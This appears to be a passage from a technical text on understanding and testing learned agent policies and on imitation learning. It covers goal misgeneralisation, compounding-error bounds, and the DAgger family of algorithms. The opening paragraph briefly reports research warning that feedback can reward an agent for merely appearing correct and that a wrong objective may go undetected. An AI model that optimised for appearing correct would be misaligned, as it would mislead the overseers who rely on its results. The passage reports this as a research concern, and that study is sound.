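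The evidence on language-model agents is thinner. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which the language model Gopher had to evaluate expressions and could ask for missing values. Gopher asked redundant questions even when no value was missing. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback may reward an agent for appearing correct, and that a small error in its objective can affect many actions before anyone notices. Grading each step of an agent's reasoning can expose local mistakes, but the review found no evidence that this detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

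### Predicting behaviour in new situations

People can know that an agent may have learned a wrong goal without knowing which one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite tendency in different mazes.

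Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then offered every agent all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair. One score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, so someone who knew only an agent's latest goal could easily mispredict its behaviour. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from the training history alone, and it worked for kinds of training they had not fitted it to.

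An account for this purpose can be as simple as a list of 24 scores. It must make correct predictions about situations that weren't used to build it, but it doesn't have to describe how the network works.

### Proving safety

To guarantee that a kart never leaves the track, an operator needs a proof about the policy that will drive it, covering every state that a stated model of the track allows. A high average score is not enough, and neither is a readable copy that agrees with the network in 99% of states, because the kart may leave the track in the other 1%. People need to understand the safety property and the model of the track, but a computer can do the formal verification even if no one can read the policy.

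Saulières suggests checking a wider range of properties, such as whether an agent uses an action that its user considers dangerous or enters certain regions of the state space. Statistical model checking estimates such properties from sampled runs, so it gives a degree of confidence but not a proof.

### Answering to the people affected

A person who is refused a loan may want to know why, and what would change the decision. The explanation has to be true of their particular case, because a rule that correctly describes 95% of a lender's decisions doesn't explain the decision for an applicant in the other 5%. Holani and colleagues list lending, medicine and critical infrastructure among the areas that need auditable models.

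Methods for algorithmic recourse try to explain why a model gave one result instead of another and to recommend steps that would lead to the other. Saulières reports that Karimi and colleagues look for the steps that demand the least of the person, because the smallest change in the data may be impossible to carry out. An applicant can pay off a debt, for example, but can't become younger. For agents that act over time, several methods can describe a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. Saulières found only one directly inspired by recourse, and it looks for a state that the agent can reach through its own actions.

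### Whether testing is enough

Extensive testing might serve most of these purposes better than a readable account of the policy. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agents had learned the wrong goal, and changing the camera exposed the robot's shortcut, without anyone inspecting a network. Tests also measure behaviour directly, while explanations can mislead.

In CoinRun, for example, each agent has a component called the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, so anyone who used them to explain the agent would expect it to stop there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

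Automated diagnosis can go wrong in the same way. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, each motion occurred more often with a particular background colour. One diagnostic method appeared to attribute the robot's failures to the stacked book. Another traced them to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background, and rebalancing the data accordingly gave a success rate of 84%.

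Tests cover only the states that someone tries. If an agent completes a thousand independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for runs drawn in the same way. A thousand CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right would not show whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or just to move right. A tester would have to suspect that the coin's position matters before thinking to vary it.

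A success rate can also improve for the wrong reason. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to remember an early cue about where to place an object. When they leaked the answer into the robots' later observations, success rose from 0.59 to 0.96, but the robots no longer needed to remember the cue. Inspecting the policies' internals only partly caught this problem. A preplanned check for unusually little stored information flagged 1 of 96 runs. An exploratory check for correct placement without enough memory flagged 11 of 15 policies at one size of leak but only 4 of 16 at another.

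In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the same as the model and make the original unnecessary. She concludes that people should use models that are readable from the start wherever the stakes are high. She also disputes that this usually reduces accuracy, at least for data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or record. Steering from camera images is a harder case. Reinforcement learning researchers have tried both approaches. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a readable stand-in for an opaque one.

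A readable policy removes the doubt about whether the explanation matches the model, but it still needs testing. Its main advantage for a tester is that it shows which cues to vary, such as the board in the warning-board rule. This advantage shrinks as the policy grows, and few people would spot a wrong cue in the 8,542 lines of the early landing clone. Tests remain necessary for most purposes, but the right test depends on what the understanding is for:

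| Purpose | Check |
|---|---|
| Teaching a skill | Novices who learn the rules do better than novices who only practise |
| Finding a wrong rule | Change one suspected cue, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes |
| Predicting behaviour | Write down predictions first, then score them in situations not used to build the account |
| Proving safety | Prove the property for the policy in use, in every state that the stated model allows |
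| Answering to those affected | Change the stated reason in that person's case and confirm that the decision changes |

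## Learning from recorded demonstrations: why errors can grow with the square of the horizon

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from an expert, and it needs only recordings. For the kart, the procedure is:

1. Record the expert driving N runs of T steps each, which gives N × T pairs of a state and the expert's action.
2. Set some whole runs aside for testing. Neighbouring frames from one run look almost alike, so splitting the frames at random would put near-copies of the training data into the test.
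3. Use a supervised learning algorithm to find the policy with the lowest average loss on the remaining pairs.
4. Measure the loss on the runs set aside. If it is low enough, let the policy drive.

In practice, most algorithms minimise a smoother loss instead of the 0-1 loss, because the 0-1 loss jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient. If the smoother loss is never below the 0-1 loss, a low value still guarantees few disagreements with the expert.

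Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. If its mistakes were independent, as when a program sorts photographs, it would make about Tε of them in a run of T steps, which Bagnell describes as the number one would hope for. The guarantee for behaviour cloning is worse by a factor of T, on the order of T²ε.

### The theorem and its proof

Ross and Bagnell assume that each step costs between 0 and 1, and they place no other condition on the cost function. If the learner's average 0-1 loss on the expert's states is ε, then

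J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

We can prove this for an expert that always takes the same action in the same state by imagining two karts, one driven by the expert and one by the learner. The karts start in the same state and hit the same bumps.

1. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, the karts take the same actions and pass through the same states.
2. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner disagrees in the state that the expert reaches at step t. The average of these probabilities over the run is ε, so they add up to Tε.
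3. The first disagreement can come at step t only if the learner disagrees in the state that the expert reaches at step t. The probability of this is at most ε_t.
4. From then on, the learner may be in states that the expert never visits, where ε gives no information about its behaviour. At worst, it pays 1 and the expert pays 0 on every step from t to the end, which is T − t + 1 steps.
5. The expected extra cost is therefore at most the sum of ε_t × (T − t + 1) over all steps. Since T − t + 1 is never more than T, this sum is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

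One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that one mistake can spoil. Early mistakes matter most, because a mistake on the last step adds at most 1 to the total cost. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the sum in step 5 is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound.

A run's total cost is at most T, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 1/T, which is 0.1% for a run of 1,000 steps. For the bound to guarantee an extra cost of at most 1 over those 1,000 steps, the error rate must be no more than one in a million. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three million independent test states with no disagreements.

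### A learner that never recovers

Consider a learner that makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is on course. Once off course, it pays 1 per step, including the step of the mistake, and never gets back. The expert pays nothing. The learner is still on course after t steps with probability (1 − ε)^t, so its expected cost at step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Over the whole run, this adds up to

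T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε.

With ε = 0.001, the expected costs are:

| Horizon T | Learner never recovers | Each mistake costs one step | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,136 | 2 | 4,000 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the cost. Doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 only triples it, because by then the learner has probably already left the course, and the cost per step can't exceed 1.

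Most real mistakes don't last forever. On the toy track, a policy that always steers straight stays at the edge until a bump knocks it back, which takes 50 steps on average. Its expected penalty nearly quadruples between 10 and 20 steps, from about 0.42 to 1.6, but only doubles between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, from about 322 to 656. A long run on this track is like many short runs in a row, each with limited damage. Bagnell therefore recommends reading T as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep causing trouble, which may be much shorter than the run.

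### Problems that reach the bound

A bound is tight if some problem actually reaches it. According to Ross and colleagues, Ross and Bagnell gave an imitation problem in which the learner's total cost is

(1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε.

A learner would have exactly this cost if it made all its mistakes on the first step. Suppose it takes a wrong turn there with probability Tε and then incurs a cost of 1 on every step, but otherwise drives just like the expert. Its average error over the expert's T steps is still ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it has a 10% chance of incurring a cost of 100, so its expected cost is 10 if the expert's cost is zero. This is the full T²ε, about twice the cost for the learner whose mistakes are spread over the run.

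Matti Kääriäinen had found a similar effect in 2006 in sequence prediction, where a program labels the items of a sequence one after another. In training, the program sees the correct previous label, but in use it has to rely on its own previous prediction. Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, gives a game with two buttons, 0 and 1, that helps to show what goes wrong. In the version below, a picture shows a 0 or a 1 in each round. In the first round, the correct button is the number in the picture. After that, the correct button is 0 if the picture matches the previous correct button and 1 if it doesn't. The learner has learned this rule but has to use its own last press in place of the previous correct button. Here it slips once, in round 2:

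| Round | Picture | Correct button | Learner's press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 (slip) |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the slip, the learner follows the expert's rule perfectly but is wrong every time. Only another slip would correct this, and the expert never demonstrated one. The learner's policy contains the expert's rule, so someone who inspected the policy could identify the rule correctly and still not see how badly the learner plays.

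The learner is wrong in round i if it has slipped an odd number of times so far. If it slips with probability ε in each round, the probability of this is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^i)/2. Adding this up over T rounds gives the expected number of wrong presses:

T/2 − [(1 − 2ε) − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε).

This is Kääriäinen's formula. With ε = 0.001, it gives about 4.7 wrong presses in 100 rounds and 17.7 in 200. A reply to the blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?* explains that the total grows roughly as εT²/2 at first, but approaches T/2 in long sequences because later slips cancel earlier ones.

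The post also describes a way to avoid this problem, which is to use a separate predictor for each label, based on the whole sequence of observations and not on the previous labels. An average error of ε then leads to only Tε mistakes. This works in the button game because the pictures don't depend on what the learner presses. It doesn't work for driving a kart, because the later images depend on how the kart has been steered and so aren't available in advance.

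### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes a learner with error rate ε and does not consider how many demonstrations it took to reach that rate. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that in Ross and Bagnell's own example, a single demonstration is enough to learn a policy as good as the expert's. The example proves that a policy with a small error rate can perform very badly, but a sensible method need not learn such a policy.

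Rajaraman and colleagues cite their 2020 result that no method can avoid the square in the worst case if the learner doesn't know how actions change the state. For some problems with |S| states and N demonstrations, every method falls short of the expert by at least |S|T²/N, ignoring constant factors. When the expert is deterministic, behaviour cloning does no worse than that.

The argument resembles the example of the learner that never recovers. At each step, the learner has a probability of about |S|/N of reaching a state that no recording covers, where it has to guess. It cannot recover from a wrong guess, so the probability that it has gone wrong by step t is about |S|t/N. Adding these probabilities over the run gives a total that grows with the square of T. With 10 states and 10,000 demonstrations, |S|/N is 0.001, the error rate in the table above.

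If the learner knows the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state, it can plan a way back to familiar states after a mistake. Rajaraman and colleagues show that an algorithm called MIMIC-MD then keeps the extra cost to about |S|T^1.5/N, and that no method can improve on the power of 1.5 in general. For a run of 100 steps, this bound is about 10 times smaller than one that grows with T^2, again ignoring constants. MIMIC-MD needs no help from the expert beyond the recordings, so the extra cost doesn't grow with the square of the horizon for every method that learns from recordings.

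Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, writes that one class of fully offline methods "can produce policies with quadratically compounding errors". Whether they do depends on the task and the loss. For example, later work on cloning with a logarithmic loss found conditions under which the extra error doesn't grow with the horizon.

### When actions are continuous

The theorem is of little use for continuous actions, such as steering angles, because it relies on the 0-1 loss. A learner that is off by a hundredth of a degree in every state has a loss of 1, the same as one that always steers into the barrier. Researchers therefore usually measure the average distance between the learner's action and the expert's, but even when this distance is small, errors can grow faster than the square of the horizon.

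Suppose a system is so unstable that any deviation from the expert's path doubles at each step. A deviation of one millimetre then exceeds a metre after ten steps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a cloned policy choosing each action from the current state alone can meet a standard bound on its training error and still have errors that grow as 2^T.

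The same paper analyses action chunking, in which a robot predicts its next k actions together and carries them out before choosing again. If the policy fits the expert well over a whole chunk, the growth falls to about (k + 1)^(T/k). For a run of 20 steps, this is 6^4 = 1,296 with chunks of five actions and 11^2 = 121 with chunks of ten, compared with 2^20, about a million, without chunking. A policy that predicts each action from an earlier state achieves the same reduction without chunks. The early flight clones also paired actions with earlier states, but to allow for the pilot's reaction time.

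Errors can also grow much more slowly than the square of the horizon T. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) derives a bound that grows only in proportion to T under two main conditions. The system must be stable under the expert's control, so that small disturbances die away, and the learner's action probabilities must change only slightly when the state changes slightly. The second condition rules out policies that switch abruptly between actions, as decision trees do at their thresholds.

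### Recognising compounding error in practice

The typical sign is a low error on held-out recordings but poor performance once the learner is in control, as with the racing kart that kept leaving the road. The low held-out error rules out some other explanations, such as the learner having merely memorised its training data.

Varying the length of the run gives more direct evidence. If doubling the run roughly quadruples the extra cost over the expert's, mistakes are probably leading to further mistakes. If the extra cost only doubles, the learner may be recovering from each mistake, though perhaps slowly. The test works best on runs that aren't much longer than the effective horizon. At 1,000 steps, doubling the run only about doubles the extra cost of the policy that always steers straight, even though that policy spends about a third of its time at the edge.

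It also helps to train on larger and larger sets of recordings and see whether the driving improves. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) distinguishes three reasons why a learner may do worse than the expert:

- The training algorithm has failed to find the best policy available to it.
- There are too few demonstrations.
- No policy that the learner can represent matches the expert's.

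More recordings of the same kind reduce only the errors caused by having too few demonstrations. If the best available policy still disagrees with the expert in 0.1% of the expert's states, the bound for a run of 1,000 steps stays at 1,000 no matter how many recordings there are.

More recordings can also fail to help because they show the same situations again, such as driving in the middle of the road. Bagnell gives two objections to collecting examples of every situation instead. The number of possible images is enormous, and even with all of them, the learner may be unable to represent one policy that handles them all. Pomerleau's shifted images were a compromise, since they added only views from slightly off course, which the van was likely to encounter.

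These signs don't prove that small mistakes are accumulating, because the clone that watched the dashboard light would have shown them too. The start of a failed run may help distinguish the two problems. A drifting kart usually drives well until a small error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, while the clone with the dashboard light can fail at its first stop on a familiar road. Retraining with the light masked fixes that clone but doesn't help a kart that drifts.

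## Learning from an expert who labels the learner's own states: from forward training to DAgger

A program learning to drive a kart needs examples of how to steer when it drifts towards the edge of the track, but recordings of a good driver contain few of them. Interactive imitation supplies these examples by letting the learner drive and asking the expert for the right action in each state the learner reaches. The expert can be a person who watches the screen and moves a joystick, while the program saves the joystick positions as labels without using them to steer.

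The states the expert labels depend on the policy that collected them, and training on the new labels changes that policy. The labels may therefore cover states that the new policy no longer visits. Researchers dealt with this by freezing the policy one time step at a time, by changing it very slowly, and eventually by keeping all the old labels.

### One policy for every step

Ross and Bagnell proposed forward training in 2010. It trains a separate policy for each step of the run:

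1. Ask the expert for the right action in a sample of starting states, and train policy 1 on the answers.
2. Let policy 1 drive for one step, ask the expert about the states it reaches, and train policy 2 on those answers.
3. Let policies 1 and 2 drive for one step each, train policy 3 on the states they reach, and continue until there are T policies.

A policy does not change after it is trained, so the distribution of states at the next step is fixed before the next policy starts learning. Each policy therefore acts on the same distribution of states in use as in training.

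The drawback of forward training is that it needs a separate policy for each step. A lap of the kart game takes about 1,000 steering decisions, so it would need about 1,000 policies, trained one after another, and the kart couldn't finish a lap until the last one was ready. The policies also share no data, so if the same bend appears at steps 499 and 500, the expert has to teach it twice. Anyone trying to understand how the driver makes decisions would have about 1,000 sets of rules to read.

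### Random mixtures of policies

SEARN avoids this by training one policy for all steps and changing it slowly. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, designed it for tasks such as labelling each word of a sentence with its part of speech. The training sentences come with correct labels, so an answer key plays the expert. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy on the training sentences. In the first round, this policy is the answer key.
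2. At each word, try every possible label, let the current policy finish the sentence, and measure the loss. The cost of a label is the difference between its loss and that of the best label.
3. Train a classifier to choose labels with a low cost.
4. Mix the classifier into the policy. At each word, the new policy uses the classifier with a small probability β and the old policy otherwise.

At the end, SEARN removes the answer key from the mixture, because new sentences don't come with one.

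The probability β has to be small because of how step 2 measures costs. It changes one decision and leaves the rest to the old policy, so the costs are accurate only if the new classifier takes over at most once per sentence. In a sentence with T decisions, the probability that it takes over more than once is at most β²T²/2. Daumé and colleagues set β to 1/T³ and prove that after 2T³ ln T rounds the policy's loss exceeds the answer key's by at most

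2Tℓ ln T + (1 + ln T)c/T,

where ℓ is the average cost-sensitive loss of the classifiers and c is the expected loss of the worst possible labelling. The main term grows only slightly faster than T. But for a sentence of 20 words, the theorem requires about 48,000 rounds. Daumé and colleagues call these settings pessimistic, and in practice they choose β by testing on held-out data.

SEARN is hard to use on a real car, because someone would have to return the car to the same state repeatedly to try every steering angle. SMILe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced together with forward training, keeps the random mixing but asks the expert only for the right action. It starts with the expert in full control. In each round, it trains a new policy to copy the expert in the states the current mixture visits and transfers a fraction α of the expert's remaining share to that policy. With α = 0.1, the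 expert's share falls to 90%, then 81%, and reaches 12% after 20 rounds. SMILe then removes the expert and scales up the other shares.

These shares favour the oldest policies. After 20 rounds with α = 0.1, the first policy has the largest share, 11%, and the latest has 1.5%. The first policy is a plain behaviour clone, trained on states the expert visited, and it still chooses the action on about one step in nine. The guarantee for SMILe requires a much smaller α, on the order of 1/T², and about T² log T rounds, which is several million for a run of 1,000 steps, ignoring constants. A random mixture is also hard to interpret, because its action in a given state depends on which policy is drawn.

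### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, produces a single policy that need not act at random. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy.
2. In round i, run the task several times. At each step, the expert takes control with probability β_i, and the current policy acts otherwise.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in every state visited, whoever was in control, and add these pairs to the dataset.
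4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset, including the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, then return the policy that performs best in validation.

Usually β_1 = 1 and β_i = 0 in every later round, so the expert acts only in the first round and afterwards only labels states. The first new policy is then a behaviour clone. Alternatively, β_i can be reduced gradually, for example by halving it each round, because early policies make many mistakes and may waste the expert's time on states that a better policy would never reach.

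The toy track shows why DAgger keeps the old data. Suppose the learner grows a decision tree and prunes any branch that covers less than 5% of the examples. In round 1, the expert drives 1,000 steps and spends about 10 of them at the edge. Pruning removes the edge branch, so the tree always steers straight. In round 2, this tree drives and spends about 322 steps at the edge, and the expert labels each one "inwards". Edge states now make up 17% of the dataset, so the branch survives and the next tree steers correctly.

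If the learner trained only on the latest round, pruning would remove the branch again after round 3, because the correct tree is at the edge on only 1% of its steps. Edge states still make up 11% of the pooled data. Their share would drop below 5% after round 8, which is a reason to return the best policy instead of the last.

The new labels can also separate rules that the recordings could not. When the clone that brakes if the dashboard light is on drives toward a pedestrian, the light stays off, and the expert labels frame after frame "brake". The recordings had only one frame per stop in which the driver braked with the light off, so the light predicted braking well there, but it predicts braking poorly once the new frames are added. DAgger doesn't look for informative states, though. On the practice track with a warning board at every bend, the learner never meets a bend without a board,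 however badly it drives, so the expert's labels still fit both braking rules.

### What a low error on the learner's own states guarantees

Suppose a policy π disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that π itself visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

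The proof compares runs in which the learner hands control to the expert one step later each time. For a run of three steps, there are four cases:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Expert | Expert | Expert |
| B | Learner | Expert | Expert |
| C | Learner | Learner | Expert |
| D | Learner | Learner | Learner |

Run A has expected cost J(π*), and run D has expected cost J(π). The difference J(π) − J(π*) is the sum of three differences in expected cost: B minus A, C minus B and D minus C.

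In runs B and C, the learner acts at step 1, so both runs reach step 2 with the same distribution of states. At step 2, the expert acts in B and the learner acts in C. If they would choose the same action, the runs don't differ. If they disagree, which happens with probability ε_2, the learner's action adds at most u to the total cost, because the expert acts from step 3 onwards in both runs. So the expected cost of C is at most uε_2 higher than that of B.

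The same argument bounds the first difference by uε_1 and the last by uε_3. The three probabilities average ε, so they add up to 3ε, and the total difference is at most 3uε. With T steps, the bound is uTε.

Behaviour cloning has a bound of T²ε because its ε measures mistakes only in states the expert visits, and one mistake could spoil every remaining step. Here ε also counts the mistakes the learner makes after it has gone off course. In the proof, each mistake therefore adds only the damage that would remain if an expert took over afterwards.

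### Recoverability

The quantity u measures recoverability. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe a closely related constant as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

The only possible mistake on the toy track is to steer straight when the car is at the edge. This usually leaves the car there for only one more step before the expert brings it back, so u is about 0.97. The policy that always steers straight disagrees with the expert on about 322 of its 1,000 steps, so the bound on its extra penalty is about 312. Its actual extra penalty is also about 312, since its penalty is about 322 and the expert's is about 10.

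Swamy and colleagues describe the other extreme, a task they call CLIFF, in which one wrong action leads to a state with no way out. If the learner falls at the first step and receives a penalty of 1 on every step of the run, even a perfect expert can't reduce the total penalty. Then u is T, and the bound uTε becomes T²ε, the same as for behaviour cloning.

A better analysis would not remove this T² factor. In the earlier example, the learner takes one ruinous turn at the first step with probability Tε and otherwise agrees with the expert. Its error on its own states is also ε, but its expected cost is still T²ε when the expert's is zero. Extra labels help only if they lower ε. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) makes the same point with a walker who missteps equally often on a flat field and on a narrow mountain ridge.

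Most tasks lie between these extremes, and u depends on the expert as well as the task. For example, a rally driver may recover from a skid that would put an ordinary driver in a ditch. If the loss is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, because a single wrong action adds one disagreement and the expert, who acts from then on, adds none.

### How a no-regret learner finds such a policy

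The theorem requires a policy with low error on the states it visits itself, but DAgger trains on states visited by earlier policies. Ross and colleagues address this mismatch with online learning, in which a learner repeatedly commits to a policy and only afterwards sees the loss function for that round. The learner's average regret is its average loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if the loss functions keep changing.

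Let π_i be the policy that drives in round i. For any policy π, let ℓ_i(π) be the average loss of π on the states that π_i visits, using the 0-1 loss or a smoother loss that is never below it. For now, suppose that the expert never takes control. The proof has four steps:

1. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in the class on the states from all N rounds, and let γ_N be the average regret. By definition, the average of ℓ_1(π_1), ℓ_2(π_2), …, ℓ_N(π_N) is then ε_N + γ_N.
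2. Each ℓ_i(π_i) is the loss of π_i on the states that π_i itself visits.
3. At least one of the N policies does no worse than their average. Its loss on its own states is therefore at most ε_N + γ_N.
4. By the previous theorem, this policy has a total cost of at most J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

As N grows, γ_N goes to zero and the bound approaches J(π*) + uTε_N. The argument holds even if the policies don't converge, but it doesn't guarantee that the last one is good. The bound on the loss in step 3 also holds on average for a policy picked at random from the N policies.

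DAgger retrains on all the data collected so far, an online learning method called follow-the-leader. Its average regret approaches zero if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. Policies trained with the current round's data included would have no regret, but DAgger chooses each policy before collecting that data. After n rounds, one more round changes only about 1/n of the dataset, and strong convexity ensures that the minimum of the loss moves by a similarly small amount. The total regret is therefore at most on the order of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. Ignoring constants, the average is 0.18 after 20 rounds and 0.007 after 1,000.

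γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N, so uTγ_N stays below a constant if the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT. When mistakes are easy to repair, this is far fewer rounds than SMILe's T² log T.

Letting the expert take control adds a term to the bound because some of the data come from states that the learner wouldn't have reached alone. In round i, the expert takes control at least once over T steps with probability at most Tβ_i. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the expert takes control only in round 1, the extra loss over N rounds is at most 2/N. If β_i instead halves each round and T is 1,000, the bound on the extra loss is about 32/N, which is useless for 20 rounds because it exceeds the maximum loss of 1.

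The proof so far also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With m runs per round, N rounds and losses between 0 and 1, sampling adds at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)) to the loss, with probability at least 1 − δ. Getting this below 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about six million runs in total. Ross and colleagues expect that a sharper analysis could reduce the required number from the order of T² to nearly T. Still, the theorem helps explain why the method can work but gives little indication of how many laps a particular kart needs.

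### The assumptions

The guarantee needs a no-regret learner, which is a problem for readable policies. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang (2022) point out that convexity is hard to establish for rule-based policies such as decision trees. They also prove that for any horizon of at least three steps, there is a task and a class of policies for which every learner that picks one policy from the class each round, even at random, has total regret that grows in proportion to N, so its average regret does not go to zero.

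Training with a smoother, convex loss is a common way around this. But if the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, the policy that minimizes this loss may be very different from the one with the fewest disagreements. Li and Zhang instead allow mixtures of policies, on which the loss is linear. One of their algorithms needs on the order of 1/γ² rounds to reach an average regret of γ, and another needs on the order of 1/γ. For γ = 0.01, that is 10,000 or 100 rounds, ignoring constants. But the learned policy is then a random mixture again, which is harder to read than a single tree.

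Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022) prove in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* that if the policy class contains the expert's policy, DAgger's total regret stays below a constant however many rounds it runs. They also add a regularisation term that discourages large changes to the policy. For smooth convex losses, this version keeps the constant bound when the class is expressive enough, and otherwise its total regret grows no faster than √N.

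The policy class must also contain some policy that does well on the pooled states, or ε_N will be large. This is harder than doing well on the expert's states alone, because the pool includes the unusual states that early policies reached. If the learner can't distinguish a sharp bend from a gentle one, more labels won't help it treat them differently.

Finally, the expert has to choose an action in any state the learner reaches. This is easy for a planning algorithm or a trained network, which is why a variant called Q-DAgger can extract decision trees from networks. It is harder for people. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) note in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that a person labelling live has to give fast control signals that have no effect on what happens next. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees the car respond and adjusts. Without that response, the driver may give labels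 that differ from how they would actually drive. Later work has also questioned how often an interactive expert is necessary.

### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games and on handwriting recognition, using simple linear predictors throughout.

In Super Tux Kart, a human expert steered a kart at a fixed speed around a track that floats in space. The kart could fall off at any point, and the game then put it back in the middle of the track. The learner chose a steering position five times a second from a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. DAgger and SMILe each ran for 20 rounds of one lap. With DAgger, the expert drove only in the first round.

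DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15. SMILe's policy still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. Behaviour cloning, with the same kind of linear policy, didn't improve with more data.

The theory doesn't fully explain this success. The uTε theorem requires a loss that is never below the 0-1 loss, but the squared steering error that the kart's learner minimised can be far below it. The no-regret argument still guarantees a low steering error on the kart's own states, but it doesn't limit the number of falls.

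The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a near-optimal planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future. The learner saw a coded description of the squares around Mario and chose which of four buttons to press. Ross and colleagues scored each policy by how far Mario got before he died, finished the stage or ran out of time. The stages were randomly generated and averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Each method had 20 rounds of 5,000 examples.

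The behaviour clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed what to do when Mario was right beside an obstacle. Under DAgger, the learner also got stuck at first, but the planner labelled those states and later policies learned to jump free. DAgger's policies travelled about 3,000 units and outperformed SMILe and every setting of SEARN that the researchers tried.

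Halving β each round was the best schedule for handing control to the expert, although the theory favours a different one. It gave a distance of 3,030, against 2,980 when the planner acted only in the first round. The difference is under 2%, but Ross and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for it. An early policy that gets stuck produces hundreds of nearly identical examples, while a planner that occasionally takes over frees Mario and lets him reach new places. But too much help slowed learning. When β fell by only 10% per round, performance was still improving after round 20.

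For handwriting, the task was to read about 6,600 words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. The researchers trained on nine tenths of the words, tested on the rest, and rotated the parts. The results were as follows:

| Training method | Correct characters |
|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
| With the true previous letter as a clue | 83.6% |
| DAgger, with the predicted previous letter as a clue | 85.5% |

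The improvement over training with true letters is smaller than in the games, probably because a wrong letter changes only the 26 inputs that encode the previous letter and leaves the 128 pixels of the next letter the same. For the same reason, SEARN did about as well as DAgger here even when it replaced its whole policy every round, a setting that was unstable in Mario.

These experiments are good evidence that expert labels for the learner's own states can fix failures that more demonstrations don't. Ross and colleagues didn't vary the length of the task, so the experiments don't test whether the extra cost grows in proportion to T.

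### AggreVaTe: asking what an action will cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, which can lead it to choose a disastrous policy. Suppose a car drives along a cliff road for 1,000 steps, and no available policy matches the expert exactly. One policy stays on the road but differs harmlessly from the expert on 5% of steps. Another drives off the cliff at the first step and then holds the wheel straight, as the expert would from there. This second policy disagrees with the expert on only 0.1% of steps, so it scores better by DAgger's measure.

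Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give a similar cliff example and propose a remedy called AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate. It trains the learner on the expert's cost-to-go, which is the total cost from a given action to the end of the run if the expert makes all later decisions. Each training example takes one run:

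1. Let the current policy drive up to a randomly chosen step. In the first round, the expert drives instead.
2. Try some action at that step.
3. Let the expert finish the run, and add up the cost from the tried action onwards.
4. Store the state, the step, the action and this cost.

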